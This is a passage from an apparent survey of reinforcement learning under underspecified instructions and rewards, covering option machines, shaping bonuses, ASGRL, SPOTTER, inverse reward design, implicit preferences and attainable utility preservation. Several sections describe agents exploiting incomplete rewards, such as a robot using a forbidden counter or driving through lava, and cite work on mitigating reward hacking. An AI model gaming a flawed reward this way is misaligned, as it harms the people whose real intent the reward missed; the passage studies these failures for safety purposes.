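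The third set of tests was *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent had to carry out new instructions without further training. It had to combine options it had already learned, either in isolation or as part of other tasks.

| World | Training of the options | Sketches | Fixed option machine | Greedy | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | in isolation | 0.09 | 0.60 | not applicable | not applicable |
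| Maze | in other tasks | 0.49 | 0.54 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Craft | in isolation | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Craft | in other tasks | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The numbers are average environment rewards over 1,000 test episodes. The fixed option machine had the highest reward in all four rows, but its lead in the second row was small. The maze instructions permit only one option at a time, so the greedy and sticky rules don't apply there.

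The very low scores for sketches in the craft world should be read with some caution. Andreas and colleagues report a completion rate of 0.77 in their own test on two unseen craft tasks. They measured this after training had converged, and some of their results are from after 3 million episodes, while the learning curves from den Hengst and colleagues end at about 1.5 million. The difference in training may explain part of the gap. Option machines also have an event detector that signals when a step is finished, whereas a sketch-based learner has to work this out.

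The greedy and sticky rules did surprisingly badly with options from other tasks. Den Hengst and colleagues attribute this to how options receive credit. The policy for collecting wood, for example, might learn to go on to the workbench, because that step came next in training and led to a reward. In a new task that doesn't need the workbench, the detour wastes time and may use up the wood. This affects the fixed rule less because it divides every episode between the options in the same way. In these tests, letting the agent choose between permitted options lowered its reward, even though leaving such choices open is one of the method's attractions.

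### A bonus for the wrong door

Den Hengst and colleagues tuned the shaping reward for each world. The best value was 0.1 in the craft world and 0 in the maze. In the craft world, a change of machine state means the agent has completed a necessary step, so a bonus for it rewards progress on the task. In the maze, it means only that the agent has gone through a door.

An invented example shows the problem. A room has two doors. The wrong one is 2 moves away and leads to a dead end. The right one is 4 moves away, and the goal room, which gives a reward of 1, is 6 moves beyond it. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on the *n*th move counts for 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of its value. Early in training, the agent rarely finds its way to the goal even after going through the right door. Let *p* be the probability that it does so in those 6 moves. With a shaping reward of 0.1, the expected returns for the first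 option are

wrong door: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090,

right door: 0.1 × 0.9³ + *p* × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.073 + 0.387*p*.

| Shaping reward | Wrong door | Right door, *p* = 1% | Right door, *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.460 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.387 |

With the bonus, the wrong door has the higher return until *p* reaches about 4%. The agent therefore learns to use the wrong door and gets less practice beyond the right one, so *p* may never reach that threshold. Without the bonus, the right door has the higher return as soon as *p* is above zero, but the difference is so small at first that learning may be slow.

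In this example a fully trained agent would still do better with the right door, but on a longer route the bonus might change which policy is best. If the goal were 40 moves from the start instead of 10, an agent that never made a mistake would get a return of about 0.073 + 0.016 = 0.089 from the right door and still 0.090 from the wrong one.

Shaping rewards of the form γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), like those Grzes and Kudenko derive from a plan, avoid this second problem because any unearned gain is cancelled by the end of the episode. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0.1 after the agent passes through a door and 0 before that and at the end of the episode. If the agent goes through the wrong door on its second move, it gains 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.081. If the episode ends on the third move, it loses 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this form and calculates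 Φ automatically by treating the reward machine itself as a small decision problem. The fixed bonus in an option machine doesn't have this form, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

### Which omissions slow learning

The guarantee covers the best policy but not how long the agent takes to find it, and the evidence on whether written instructions speed up learning is mixed. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to judge whether an agent's actions fit an instruction, and used its judgement as a shaping reward. They knew that such instructions are often incomplete. "Jump over the snake", for example, doesn't mention that the agent may have to walk up to the snake first. On 15 tasks in *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for an agent given the same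 amount of training without language.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that such gains come from comparison with weak learners. Their baseline had an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which made it much better at exploring. They added language-based shaping rewards in three rooms of the same game, using instructions from game forums. They tested rewards from a trained network and also simulated rewards by comparing the agent's behaviour with known correct routes, which let them control the errors.

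| Shaping reward added to the baseline | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| For exact matches in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also for partial matches, at half size | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Also for matches in the wrong order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| From a trained network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

A higher learning score means the agent succeeded earlier and more often in training. Rewards for partial matches had much the same effect as the bonus for the wrong door. When the instructions could be followed in any order, the agent kept trying to carry out the last one, "walk left to the door", although the door was locked and it hadn't fetched the key. Learning suffered badly even though these shaping rewards had a form that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

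The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Without the exploration reward, the learner in the 2023 study failed in all three rooms, but exact language rewards allowed it to succeed. Language can help a learner that explores poorly and hold back one that explores well. Even a perfect reward for following instructions steers the agent away from good solutions that the instruction doesn't mention. In one room, for example, the baseline agent found it could jump off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder.

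Huang and colleagues also tested less detailed instructions. One version skipped intermediate steps but kept the actions and places for the remaining steps. The other kept the whole sequence of places but removed every action, so "jump to the yellow rope" became "to the yellow rope".

Skipping steps caused no statistically significant loss of learning speed. Removing the actions made learning slower and much less consistent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the learner can fill in a few missing steps from the ones around them, but has to start almost from scratch when a whole kind of information is missing. The experiment covers only one game and one kind of information, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it fits the maze result, where at every step the detector left out which door was the right one.

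### What the method still needs

Den Hengst and colleagues describe their approach as robust against underspecified instructions. The maze tests support this for one kind of gap, in which the instruction is correct but the detector can't confirm that the agent has followed it. According to Andreas and colleagues, the directions in the original maze always describe a workable route, though perhaps not the shortest. Den Hengst and colleagues did not test instructions with missing steps or bad advice. An option machine might cope with both, since its policies learn from reward, but several tasks share each policy, so a change that makes up for a bad instruction in one recipe could spoil the same step in another.

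The method also depends on a correct reward, as the tea-making learner did. If the reward leaves out a requirement, adding it to the instruction may not help, because the instruction is only advice. For example, if the user tells the robot to stay off the counter but the reward has no penalty for climbing on it, the policy for *make-topping* can still learn to use the counter when that saves time. A reward machine with the same rule and a detector for the counter would withhold the reward. Treating instructions as advice therefore protects the user against mistakes in the instruction, but loses a binding instruction's protection against mistakes in the reward.

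Option machines also require the event detector. If it misses *smooth*, the machine keeps permitting only *mix*, and if it reports *golden* too early, the agent puts a topping on a raw pie. Den Hengst and colleagues assume a suitable detector is available, either written by hand or trained in advance.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for related methods by allowing for detectors that make mistakes. Its system, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine from histories that give the probability that each event has occurred, and learns a new one when the agent's experience no longer fits the current one. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines. But it still needs the environment to signal when the agent has reached the goal, and it can't recover a distinction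 that the sensors never pick up, such as the one between the two doors.

Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, address the problem that a detector's definition of an event may not suit the situation. A robot can inspect a pipe roughly on a routine round, but in an emergency it may have to look from closer up or from a different angle. With a fixed detector, "inspect the pipe" means the same thing in both cases, and any change requires new training. Their policy takes the criterion, such as the maximum distance from which a reading counts, as an additional input. One trained policy can then handle many criteria, but someone has to supply the right one, and the agent's only task is again to complete the instruction.

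*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) comes closer to the original idea of advice. Its agent receives written tips that usually don't add up to a full procedure, and the environment reward defines the task. The agent has no transducer or event detector. At regular intervals, a high-level policy compares the current state with each tip and selects the most relevant one. A low-level policy then uses that tip to choose the next few actions. On RTFM (*Read to Fight Monsters*), a game benchmark that requires reading, the system outperformed two earlier methods that process all the text together.

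The selector also gets an extra reward when the states the agent visits resemble the chosen tip in the system's internal representation. Because the environment reward is rare, the selector also learns from a model that predicts rewards. This model can be inaccurate and mislead the selector early in training, while the low-level policy is still poor, so Zhang and colleagues added the extra reward to counter that. The extra reward carries a risk similar to that of the door bonus, since behaviour can match a tip closely without bringing the agent nearer to its goal.

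## A partly wrong model as a guide: the household robot and the locked door

A planning model can contain false statements as well as gaps and still help a learner. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, describe a robot in a small grid house that has to reach a marked square behind a locked door. It must pick up the red key, recharge at a dock, open the door and go through. To save the robot some trial and error, a user writes a planning model of the task and makes three mistakes:

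- The user forgets that the house has several keys and only one fits, so in the model any key opens the door.
- The user doesn't know that the robot has a small battery, so the model contains nothing about charging.
- The user expects the door to stay open once the robot is inside, but it closes by itself.

The marks on the gripper's actions showed which parts were doubtful, but this model has no such marks. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2022) presents a language for giving a learner partial knowledge, in which a query about anything the user left out returns "unknown". That would help with the battery, which the user left out, but not with the keys, because the user's statement about them is false.

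### Following the plan literally

In the user's model, the plan is to pick up a key, open the door, pass through it and go to the marked square. A system like the one that delivered coffee and mail would learn one option for each of these actions, and each mistake in the model makes the system fail in a different way.

The option for picking up a key earns its reward for any key, so it learns to fetch the nearest one, which doesn't fit. If the robot has the right key, the option for opening the door takes the shortest route to the door, and the robot runs out of power once the door is open. The option for passing through the door is supposed to end with the robot in the room and the door still open, but no such state exists. This option therefore never earns a reward, and the model fails the consistency condition from the office example. More training doesn't help, because the first two options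 already do what their rewards require and the third has a goal it can't reach.

### Keeping only the order of the facts

Guan and colleagues call their alternative *approximate symbolic-model guided reinforcement learning* (ASGRL). It uses the user's actions only as evidence of which facts must become true before which others, and doesn't try to carry out the actions themselves.

A plan puts fact *f* before fact *g* if *f* is true in some state before the first state where *g* is true. Plans may order facts differently, and the robot can't tell which plan is right. ASGRL therefore keeps only the *landmarks*, which are facts that become true in every valid plan, and the orderings that all valid plans share. If at least one plan has the order right, the shared orderings must be right.

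In one version of the household model, the user knows about the charging dock but still thinks that any of three keys will do. This model has six shortest plans, since the robot can choose any of the keys and can charge either before or after opening the door. They have these orderings in common:

- *has-key* comes before *charged* and before *door-open*,
- *charged* and *door-open* both come before *at-final-room*,
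- *at-final-room* comes before *at-destination*.

ASGRL's landmarks no longer include the false belief about the door. Apart from the goal, ASGRL uses only landmarks that are preconditions of some action, and no action requires the door to be open after the robot has gone through. The landmarks also don't specify which key to use, because no particular key appears in every plan.

A model is good enough for this purpose if it is a *minimally viable task representation*, which means it meets two conditions. First, whenever all the goal facts hold, the robot must have finished the task. Second, at least one possible run that reaches the goal must follow the order of facts in at least one of the model's plans, though all the other plans can be wrong.

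The tea request from the first example would fail the first condition, because the goal fact *tea* is also true after the robot brews the old leaves. If the user's goal facts define the task reward, which Guan and colleagues also allow, the first condition holds automatically, but the robot would earn the full reward for the poor tea. ASGRL therefore tolerates mistakes about how to reach the goal, but not about the goal itself.

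The second condition fails if the user has the order backwards. Suppose the user thinks the charging dock is behind the locked door, so in every plan the door opens before the robot charges. In every successful run the robot charges first, so no successful run fits the user's order. Guan and colleagues don't provide a test for either condition, and a user can't check the second without knowing how the real task works.

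### Several ways to reach each landmark

The order alone doesn't tell the robot which key to take. ASGRL deals with this by learning several options for each landmark, which Guan and colleagues call skills, and rewarding them for ending in different low-level states. The procedure has three parts:

1. Extract the landmarks and choose an order that fits their constraints.
2. For each landmark, train *k* skills. Each one stops as soon as the landmark is true, and the next landmark's skills start from the states where it stops.
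3. Train a meta-controller to choose one skill for each landmark, with a reward for reaching the final goal.

All the skills and the meta-controller learn at the same time. When skill *z* reaches its landmark in state *s*, it receives

1 + α log *p*(*z* | *s*),

and it receives 0 everywhere else. Here *p*(*z* | *s*) is the probability that skill *z* was running, given that the robot ended up in *s*. The program estimates it by counting past visits. If only one skill ever ends in *s*, the probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the skill receives the full reward. The more skills share an end state, the less each of them receives. The weight α is small enough to keep the total above zero, so reaching the landmark is always better than missing it.

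An invented layout shows how this separates the skills. The yellow key is 5 moves away, the green key 8 and the red key 12. With a discount factor of 0.95 and α = 0.5, a skill has the following value at the start if it shares its key equally with the others that go there:

| Key | One skill goes there | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.815 | 0.532 | 0.367 |
| Green | 0.698 | 0.456 | 0.315 |
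| Red | 0.569 | 0.372 | 0.256 |

Without the diversity term, every skill would go to the yellow key. If all three skills do so when the term is included, each gets only 0.367, so one of them does better by switching to the green key. The two still fetching the yellow key then get 0.532 each, and one of them does better by switching to the red key. Guan and colleagues' conference slides also show one skill for each key.

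The meta-controller now has three ways to make *has-key* true. If the robot picks up the yellow or the green key, no skill can open the door, and the attempt ends with a low value. If it picks up the red key, it can open the door and, if it has charged, reach the marked square. Because the meta-controller keeps a record of the skills it has used so far, it can learn that the red-key skill leads to success, even though *has-key* is true after all three.

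The robot's behavior therefore accounts for the missing precondition, but the planning model still lacks it. The same method works for the battery, which the user's model may not mention. The robot can open the door with or without having charged, and these are different low-level states. With two or more skills for *door-open*, at least one should therefore visit the dock on the way. This requires the learner to observe the battery level as part of the state.

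### Tests against four baselines

Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL in three simulated environments, with two versions of the household model. The last column describes a baseline that uses the same landmarks but learns only one skill per landmark.

| Test | Mistakes in the model | What the single-skill baseline does |
|---|---|---|
| Household, version 1 | any key fits; the door stays open | picks up the nearest key |
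| Household, version 2 | no locked door and no charging; the door stays open | opens the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | one piece of wood is enough for a ladder | takes one piece to the workshop |
| Mario | no tube, no hidden key and no wear on the ladder | goes down the ladder and takes only the visible key |

The Mario test is a modified version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player needs two keys, one of them hidden in a rock. The ladder breaks after one use, and the tube only leads down, so the player has to go down the tube and come back up the ladder. ASGRL learned skills for both ways down and for collecting one key or both, but only one of those four combinations leads to the door.

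The other three baselines were a learner that follows the symbolic plan as Illanes and colleagues' system does, Q-learning with shaping rewards for the number of landmarks reached, and plain Q-learning. All four baselines failed in every test. Guan and colleagues report that ASGRL had high success rates in every test, over 10 training runs with different random seeds. In a version of Mario where the learner sees only images, its average success rate was 0.9.

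The single-skill baseline provides the clearest evidence, because it differs from ASGRL only in lacking diversity. The plan-following baseline's failure in the house is less informative, because the false belief about the door is enough to stop it in both versions. Those tests therefore don't measure how much damage the other mistakes would do. Each environment also has a dead end on the easiest route to some landmark, which is the kind of problem that diversity solves.

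### Where diversity becomes expensive

Version 1 of the household model has five landmarks, so learning three skills for each would mean training 15 policies and would give the meta-controller 3⁵ = 243 possible chains. The right number of skills is also usually unknown in advance. A second version of ASGRL starts with few skills and adds more until it reaches a limit or finds no new end states.

A more serious problem is that any difference between low-level states counts as diversity, however trivial. If the house also had five lamps that the robot could switch on or off, each key would correspond to 2⁵ = 32 end states, and the skills could differ only in which lamps they leave on, with none of them using the red key. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning diverse skills can become intractable in very large state spaces. When the states are images, they cluster similar ones, but they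 measure similarity by comparing pixels, which may not reflect what matters for the task.

They argue that the diversity reward always encourages skills to cover all reachable end states, but their proof sketch assumes that reaching a landmark is equally valuable however long it takes. That assumption fails with discounting. If the red key in the example were 30 moves away instead of 12, fetching it would be worth only 0.226, and the third skill would get a higher value, 0.532, by sharing the yellow key.

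Diversity can also produce unwanted side effects. A skill that scratches the door while opening it ends in a new state, so it does not have to share its reward with other skills. The meta-controller's learning rule has no discount and no penalty for damage, so a chain that includes this skill gets the same value as a careful one if both reach the goal. Guan and colleagues suggest that a symbolic model could also express preferences and safety constraints, but ASGRL can use these only as landmarks, such as a fact that must become true before the robot opens the door.

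### SPOTTER: learning the action that the planner lacks

ASGRL leaves the user's model unchanged, so the robot can't use what it has learned to plan a different task. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) instead extends the model. Its example also has a locked door, but with a ball in front of it. The planner has actions for going to objects, picking them up and using a key, but it has no action for moving the ball out of the way and can't safely do so by combining the others, so it finds no plan.

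SPOTTER responds by exploring with low-level moves, checking after each one whether the planner can now reach the goal. Eventually the robot happens to move the ball aside, and the planner returns a plan to go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key. SPOTTER works backwards through this plan, much as the execution monitor did in the office, to find what must be true before the plan can start. For example, the robot's hands must be free and nothing can be blocking the door. SPOTTER then defines a new action with these conditions as its effects, and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to bring them about.

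The new action also needs preconditions. SPOTTER looks for sets of facts that the planner can reach and from which the new policy usually succeeds. It accepts a set if the low-level states that match it have an average estimated value above 0.9. It then adds the action to the planning model.

Sarathy and colleagues gave the robot three puzzles in a row: open the door, open it with the ball in the way, and reach a square in the next room with the ball in the way. SPOTTER learned the missing action in the second puzzle and used it in the third without further learning. It trained for 10,000 episodes on the first and third puzzles and 20,000 on the second. The Q-learning baselines needed around 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge.

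In a longer run on the second puzzle, one learner produced 9,049 versions of the new action by episode 29,500, all with the same policy and effects but different preconditions. The later versions generally had fewer preconditions and replaced nearly all of the earlier ones. An action added to the model too soon can therefore have more preconditions than it needs.

The method has other limits. The tests used a grid in which the outcome of every move is predictable. The learned policy would fail if the door were one cell higher or lower. Plain reinforcement learning eventually finds better solutions to any single puzzle, because SPOTTER's existing actions aren't optimal.

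SPOTTER also assumes that the actions in the model work as described, so it would not handle the household user's mistake about the keys. It stops exploring as soon as the planner finds a plan, and if any key opens the door in the model, the planner can find one from the start. SPOTTER therefore needs a correct model with an action missing, while ASGRL can use a model with false actions as long as the order of the landmarks is right.

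### Repairing models through interaction

Later work relies less on a model supplied by the user. In *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*, Sreedharan and Katz (2023) have the agent learn an optimistic symbolic model itself and use it to guide exploration. Research from 2025 and 2026 has also looked at how to use both failures and successes to correct actions that turn out to be wrong.

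*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) builds on SPOTTER's framework but allows an existing action to stop working. In its example, a robot can't reach a table because a door is closed. The robot doesn't yet know the cause, so it stops assuming that it can reach the table but still assumes that it can reach a chair or the kitchen. When it later reaches the table with the door open, it adds a version of the action that requires an open door.

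Meanwhile, the robot receives extra reward for reaching states it predicts badly, which encourages it to explore. It also makes tentative plans from the actions it has inferred so far and turns these plans into rewards for the learner. If the learner's results don't improve, the robot increases the penalty on the actions in the current plan, so the planner tends to try others. In simulated manipulation tasks with a series of unexpected changes, the method adapted faster than earlier combinations of planning and learning.

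Error messages are another source of corrections. *PSALM-V* (2025) describes a system that acts in a visual environment and revises its model of an action's preconditions and effects when the action fails. The system consistently recovered accurate planning models, while the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 never produced a valid one on their own.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model mainly from successful runs. A language model reads a game's instructions and proposes skills with preconditions and effects, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each. When a policy first succeeds, the language model compares its proposal with what happened and revises the proposal.

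The system needs a record of the whole run to find mistakes in the proposal. Suppose an iron pickaxe requires three pieces of iron but the proposal lists only two. The agent may sometimes start with two and find a third along the way, so a record of only the first and last states could hide the mistake. In Craftax, a research game similar to Minecraft, the system collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts, 1.9 times the rate of the best baseline. It reached a deeper level, the Gnomish Mines, 9.1% of the time, while earlier methods never did.

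SCALAR also handles the battery problem differently. ASGRL trains each skill only up to its own landmark and relies on having several skills to choose from. In SCALAR, a skill also receives credit for what later skills achieve, so an agent collecting iron learns not to rush to the ore if that would leave it weak and next to an enemy. In the same way, a door-opening skill could learn to recharge first, even if the model leaves out the battery. But this works only if the robot sometimes gets through the door with enough power to continue. Similarly, SCALAR starts revising a skill's preconditions in the model only after the skill has succeeded at least once.

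An agent may not need to correct its whole model before using it. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* compares its incremental updates with a method that learns a complete abstract model of a maze before planning. That method requires extensive exploration, and much of it may be in parts of the maze the robot never needs to visit.

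## Inferring what the designer left out: lava and vases

The household robot could work around its user's mistaken model because its reward specified the goal correctly. If the reward itself leaves something out, more training only makes the agent better at maximizing an incomplete reward. The agent has to infer the missing part from other evidence or act cautiously without it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot later comes to lava. Alice never thought of lava and gave it no penalty, so the robot drives into it if that is the shortest route to the target.

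### The written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, given the terrain she had in mind when she wrote it. The reward for a route ξ is *w*·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as grass cells and *w* gives each feature a weight. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, *w*\* the weights that express what she wants, and *M̃* the training environment. The likelihood of the written reward is

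*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β *w*\*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows *w̃* in the training environment, and β expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. She is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

*P*(*w*\* = *w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

Here *P*(*w*) is the prior probability, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Each term in *Z*(*w*) requires solving a separate planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum.

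In an invented example, reaching the target gives a reward of 10, and each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1. On the training map, the robot can cross either 4 cells of grass or 6 of dirt. Alice could have set the penalty at 1 or 3 for each grass cell, and at 1 or 20 for each lava cell. She chose 3 for grass and, without thinking about it, 1 for lava. Suppose β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route under the reward function it has.

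If grass really costs 3, Alice's reward leads to the dirt route, which is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her. The other reward leads to the grass route, which is worth 10 − 12 = −2. The probability that she writes 3 is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.998. If grass costs only 1, the grass route is worth 6, and the probability that she writes 3 is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶) ≈ 0.119. The training map has no lava, so both numbers for lava lead to the same behaviour.

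| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of what Alice wrote | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| Grass costs 1 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.11 |
| Lava costs 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lava costs 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The robot can treat what Alice wrote about grass as good evidence of what she wants. It learns nothing about her preferences from what she wrote about lava, so it remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

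### Planning for the worst case

That doubt protects the robot only if it affects the plan. Suppose the direct route on a new map crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses eight dirt cells.

| Route | Value if lava costs 1 | Value if lava costs 20 | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 6 | −13 | 4.1 | −13 |
| Around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

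A robot that maximizes expected value still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. It then takes the detour if at least one sampled reward has the large penalty for lava. If each draw has a 10% chance of having that penalty, the chance that at least one of 20 draws has it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

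Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case, even though it never changes which route has the highest expected value. Of the reference points tested, the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple version, the robot had a detector for each terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw sensor features, and the designer's reward came from samples of grass, dirt and target cells. In both versions, a robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, and in the simple version it avoided lava reliably. All methods did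 much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and target cells, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up.

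The inference also depends on an assumed model of how people write rewards, which treats a designer's errors as random. Real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds that the method assumes the reward is correct for the training environment. In the case of the tea request, suppose the designer tested a reward for "any tea" in a kitchen that had both kinds of leaves, and the robot brewed the old ones. The likelihood assumes that the designer was probably content with this, so the robot would become more confident that which leaves it uses doesn't matter.

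More recent methods handle such errors differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with the written reward and trains an agent on it. People then compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the system corrects the reward where it was wrongly high. On benchmarks designed to expose flawed rewards, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from scratch. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to worst-case planning. It trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one.

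### An unbroken vase

The state of a room can also be evidence of what a person wants. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the middle of the room. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

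Let θ be the weights of Alice's reward and *s*₀ the state the robot finds. The likelihood is

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = the sum of *p*(τ | θ) over all histories τ that end in *s*₀.

In the model, Alice usually chooses good actions for her reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot looks for the weights that best explain the room, taking its prior into account.

Suppose an Alice who didn't care about the vase would walk through it on half of her crossings, and an Alice who did care never would. After one crossing, the probability of an intact vase is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. If both cases are equally likely beforehand and the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares is 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. If it is still intact after five crossings, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.97. A carpet is much less informative because it looks the same whether or not she walked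 on it.

Shah and colleagues tested this in a small simulated room. The robot inferred a penalty for broken vases, added it to the reward for reaching the door, and walked around the vase. It also mistakenly inferred a small reward for carpets, because Alice's likely routes crossed them.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no more informative than Alice's number for lava, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started and considered every possible position, it spared the vase, because her route from some of those positions would have passed it.

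The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been active. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence, but it can misjudge what she wants done. In another test, the robot saw two apples in a basket and correctly inferred that it should pick more. If it had assumed that Alice had spent 100 steps collecting only those two, it would have concluded that she hardly cared about apples.

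In these tests, the robot had a complete model of the room and hand-written features such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removes the need for hand-written features and simulates backwards from the observed state to find what the user must have done. It also concludes that the state of the environment can't completely replace reward supervision.

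### Examples of finished work

A user can instead show the machine what the result should look like. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which leaves open where the shape should be, which way it should face and what should happen to the blue blocks. A collection of finished states that vary in all three respects shows that none of them matters.

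The system trains a neural network *D*, the reward model, to estimate the probability that a state *s* completes an instruction *c*. The agent receives a reward of 1 when *D*(*c*, *s*) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The network learns from the finished states as positive examples and the states the agent reaches as negative ones. As the agent improves, it reaches more states that complete the instruction, and the network learns to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the 75% of the agent's states that the network rates highest and use the rest as negative examples.

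The researchers tested the method in a grid world with 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. "North of" could mean directly above or anywhere higher up. They chose the first meaning, and the agent had to work this out from the examples. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. But the best results required more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 the success rate was 60%.

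Examples of finished states don't show the route taken to reach them, so a robot can't learn from them to stay off the kitchen counter. It might learn not to break a vase, since a room with a broken one would look unlike any of the examples. But the network might just as easily reject a room where someone had harmlessly moved a chair.

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can now replace the example collection. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the system learns a reward from such a model's comparisons of images of an agent's progress. This system outperformed even carefully hand-designed rewards. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that learned rewards in earlier systems can still encourage unwanted behaviour. It therefore uses the learned reward only for shaping, in the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. This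 limits the harm from the model's mistakes, but again requires the original reward to be complete.

### A price on closing off options

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalize an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), doesn't infer what the designer wants. Like a don't-disturb constraint, the penalty applies whatever the task, but nobody has to list what to protect.

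The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the return it could get by taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test, a box blocks the shortest way to the goal. If the agent pushes the box down, it ends up in a corner and stays there for good. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. With three extra rewards and invented values, one step might look like this:

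| Action | *Q*₁ | *Q*₂ | *Q*₃ | Total change | Penalty with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box down | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.67 × 8/20 ≈ 0.27 |
| Push the box right | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 × 2/20 ≈ 0.07 |

The goal is worth 1, and with the paper's discount factor of 0.996, two extra steps reduce that value by less than 0.01, so the agent pushes the box to the right. Random rewards can be enough because many goals depend on the same things, and a box stuck in a corner is useless for any goal that involves moving it. Five random rewards were enough in the box test, whereas Klassen and colleagues had to list by hand the animal goals that their truck should leave possible.

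*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures lost options more directly. If *s* is the current state and *s*′ the baseline state for comparison, the penalty is proportional to

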